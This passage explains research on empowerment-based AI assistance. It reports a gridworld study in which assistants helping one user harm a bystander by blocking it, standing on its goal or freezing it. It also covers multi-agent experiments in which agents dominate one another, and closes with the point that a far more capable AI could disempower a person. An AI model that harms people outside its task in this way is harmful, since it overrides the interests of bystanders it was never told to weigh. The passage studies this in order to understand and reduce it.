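An assistant that empowers its user may take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids that contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goal and got a new one when they arrived.

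The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither reward included the bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than it was when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

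| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by blocking its path or standing on its goal, and others by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant didn't move the box because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

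Letting the assistant freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two rewards. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant rewarded for empowerment had less to gain from freezing it.

Rates near 50% are less alarming than they look, because the formal definition counts any drop, however small, and the layouts were deliberately cramped. The contrast between 27% and 96% is much stronger evidence, because only the assistant's objective differed. AUP might not prevent this harm, because it tracks what the assistant could achieve, and freezing a bystander may not change that.

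Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward, with the same weight as the user's. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant must also know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula for such conflicts, but their only experiment involved one person.

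### Several agents seeking empowerment

When several agents each maximise their own empowerment, they can get in each other's way. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the actions of other agents as noise that makes an agent's own influence harder to detect. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment is

½·log₂(1 + signal/noise)

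If an agent's signal has a strength of 15 and the noise has a strength of 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If other agents raise the noise to 5, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The method adjusts each agent's actions in turn until no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own actions.

One experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way and had little individual control. When each maximised its empowerment, meaning control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100, 99 agents instead maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the others, which lined up with each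 other and lost their own freedom of direction.

In the other experiment, an elastic band joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent had a motor to swing its own pendulum. When one motor was much stronger, that agent usually held its pendulum upright and restrained the other. With similar motors, both could stand upright together, although each agent generally had less empowerment than one that dominated. Restricting each agent's reward to the angle of its own pendulum did not prevent domination.

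When one agent maximised its partner's empowerment instead, the partner reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone. These agents calculated their actions from known equations of motion, so the results may not carry over to agents that must learn how their world works. But a person dealing with a far more capable AI system would be like the weaker pendulum, and the outcome would depend heavily on whose empowerment the system maximised.
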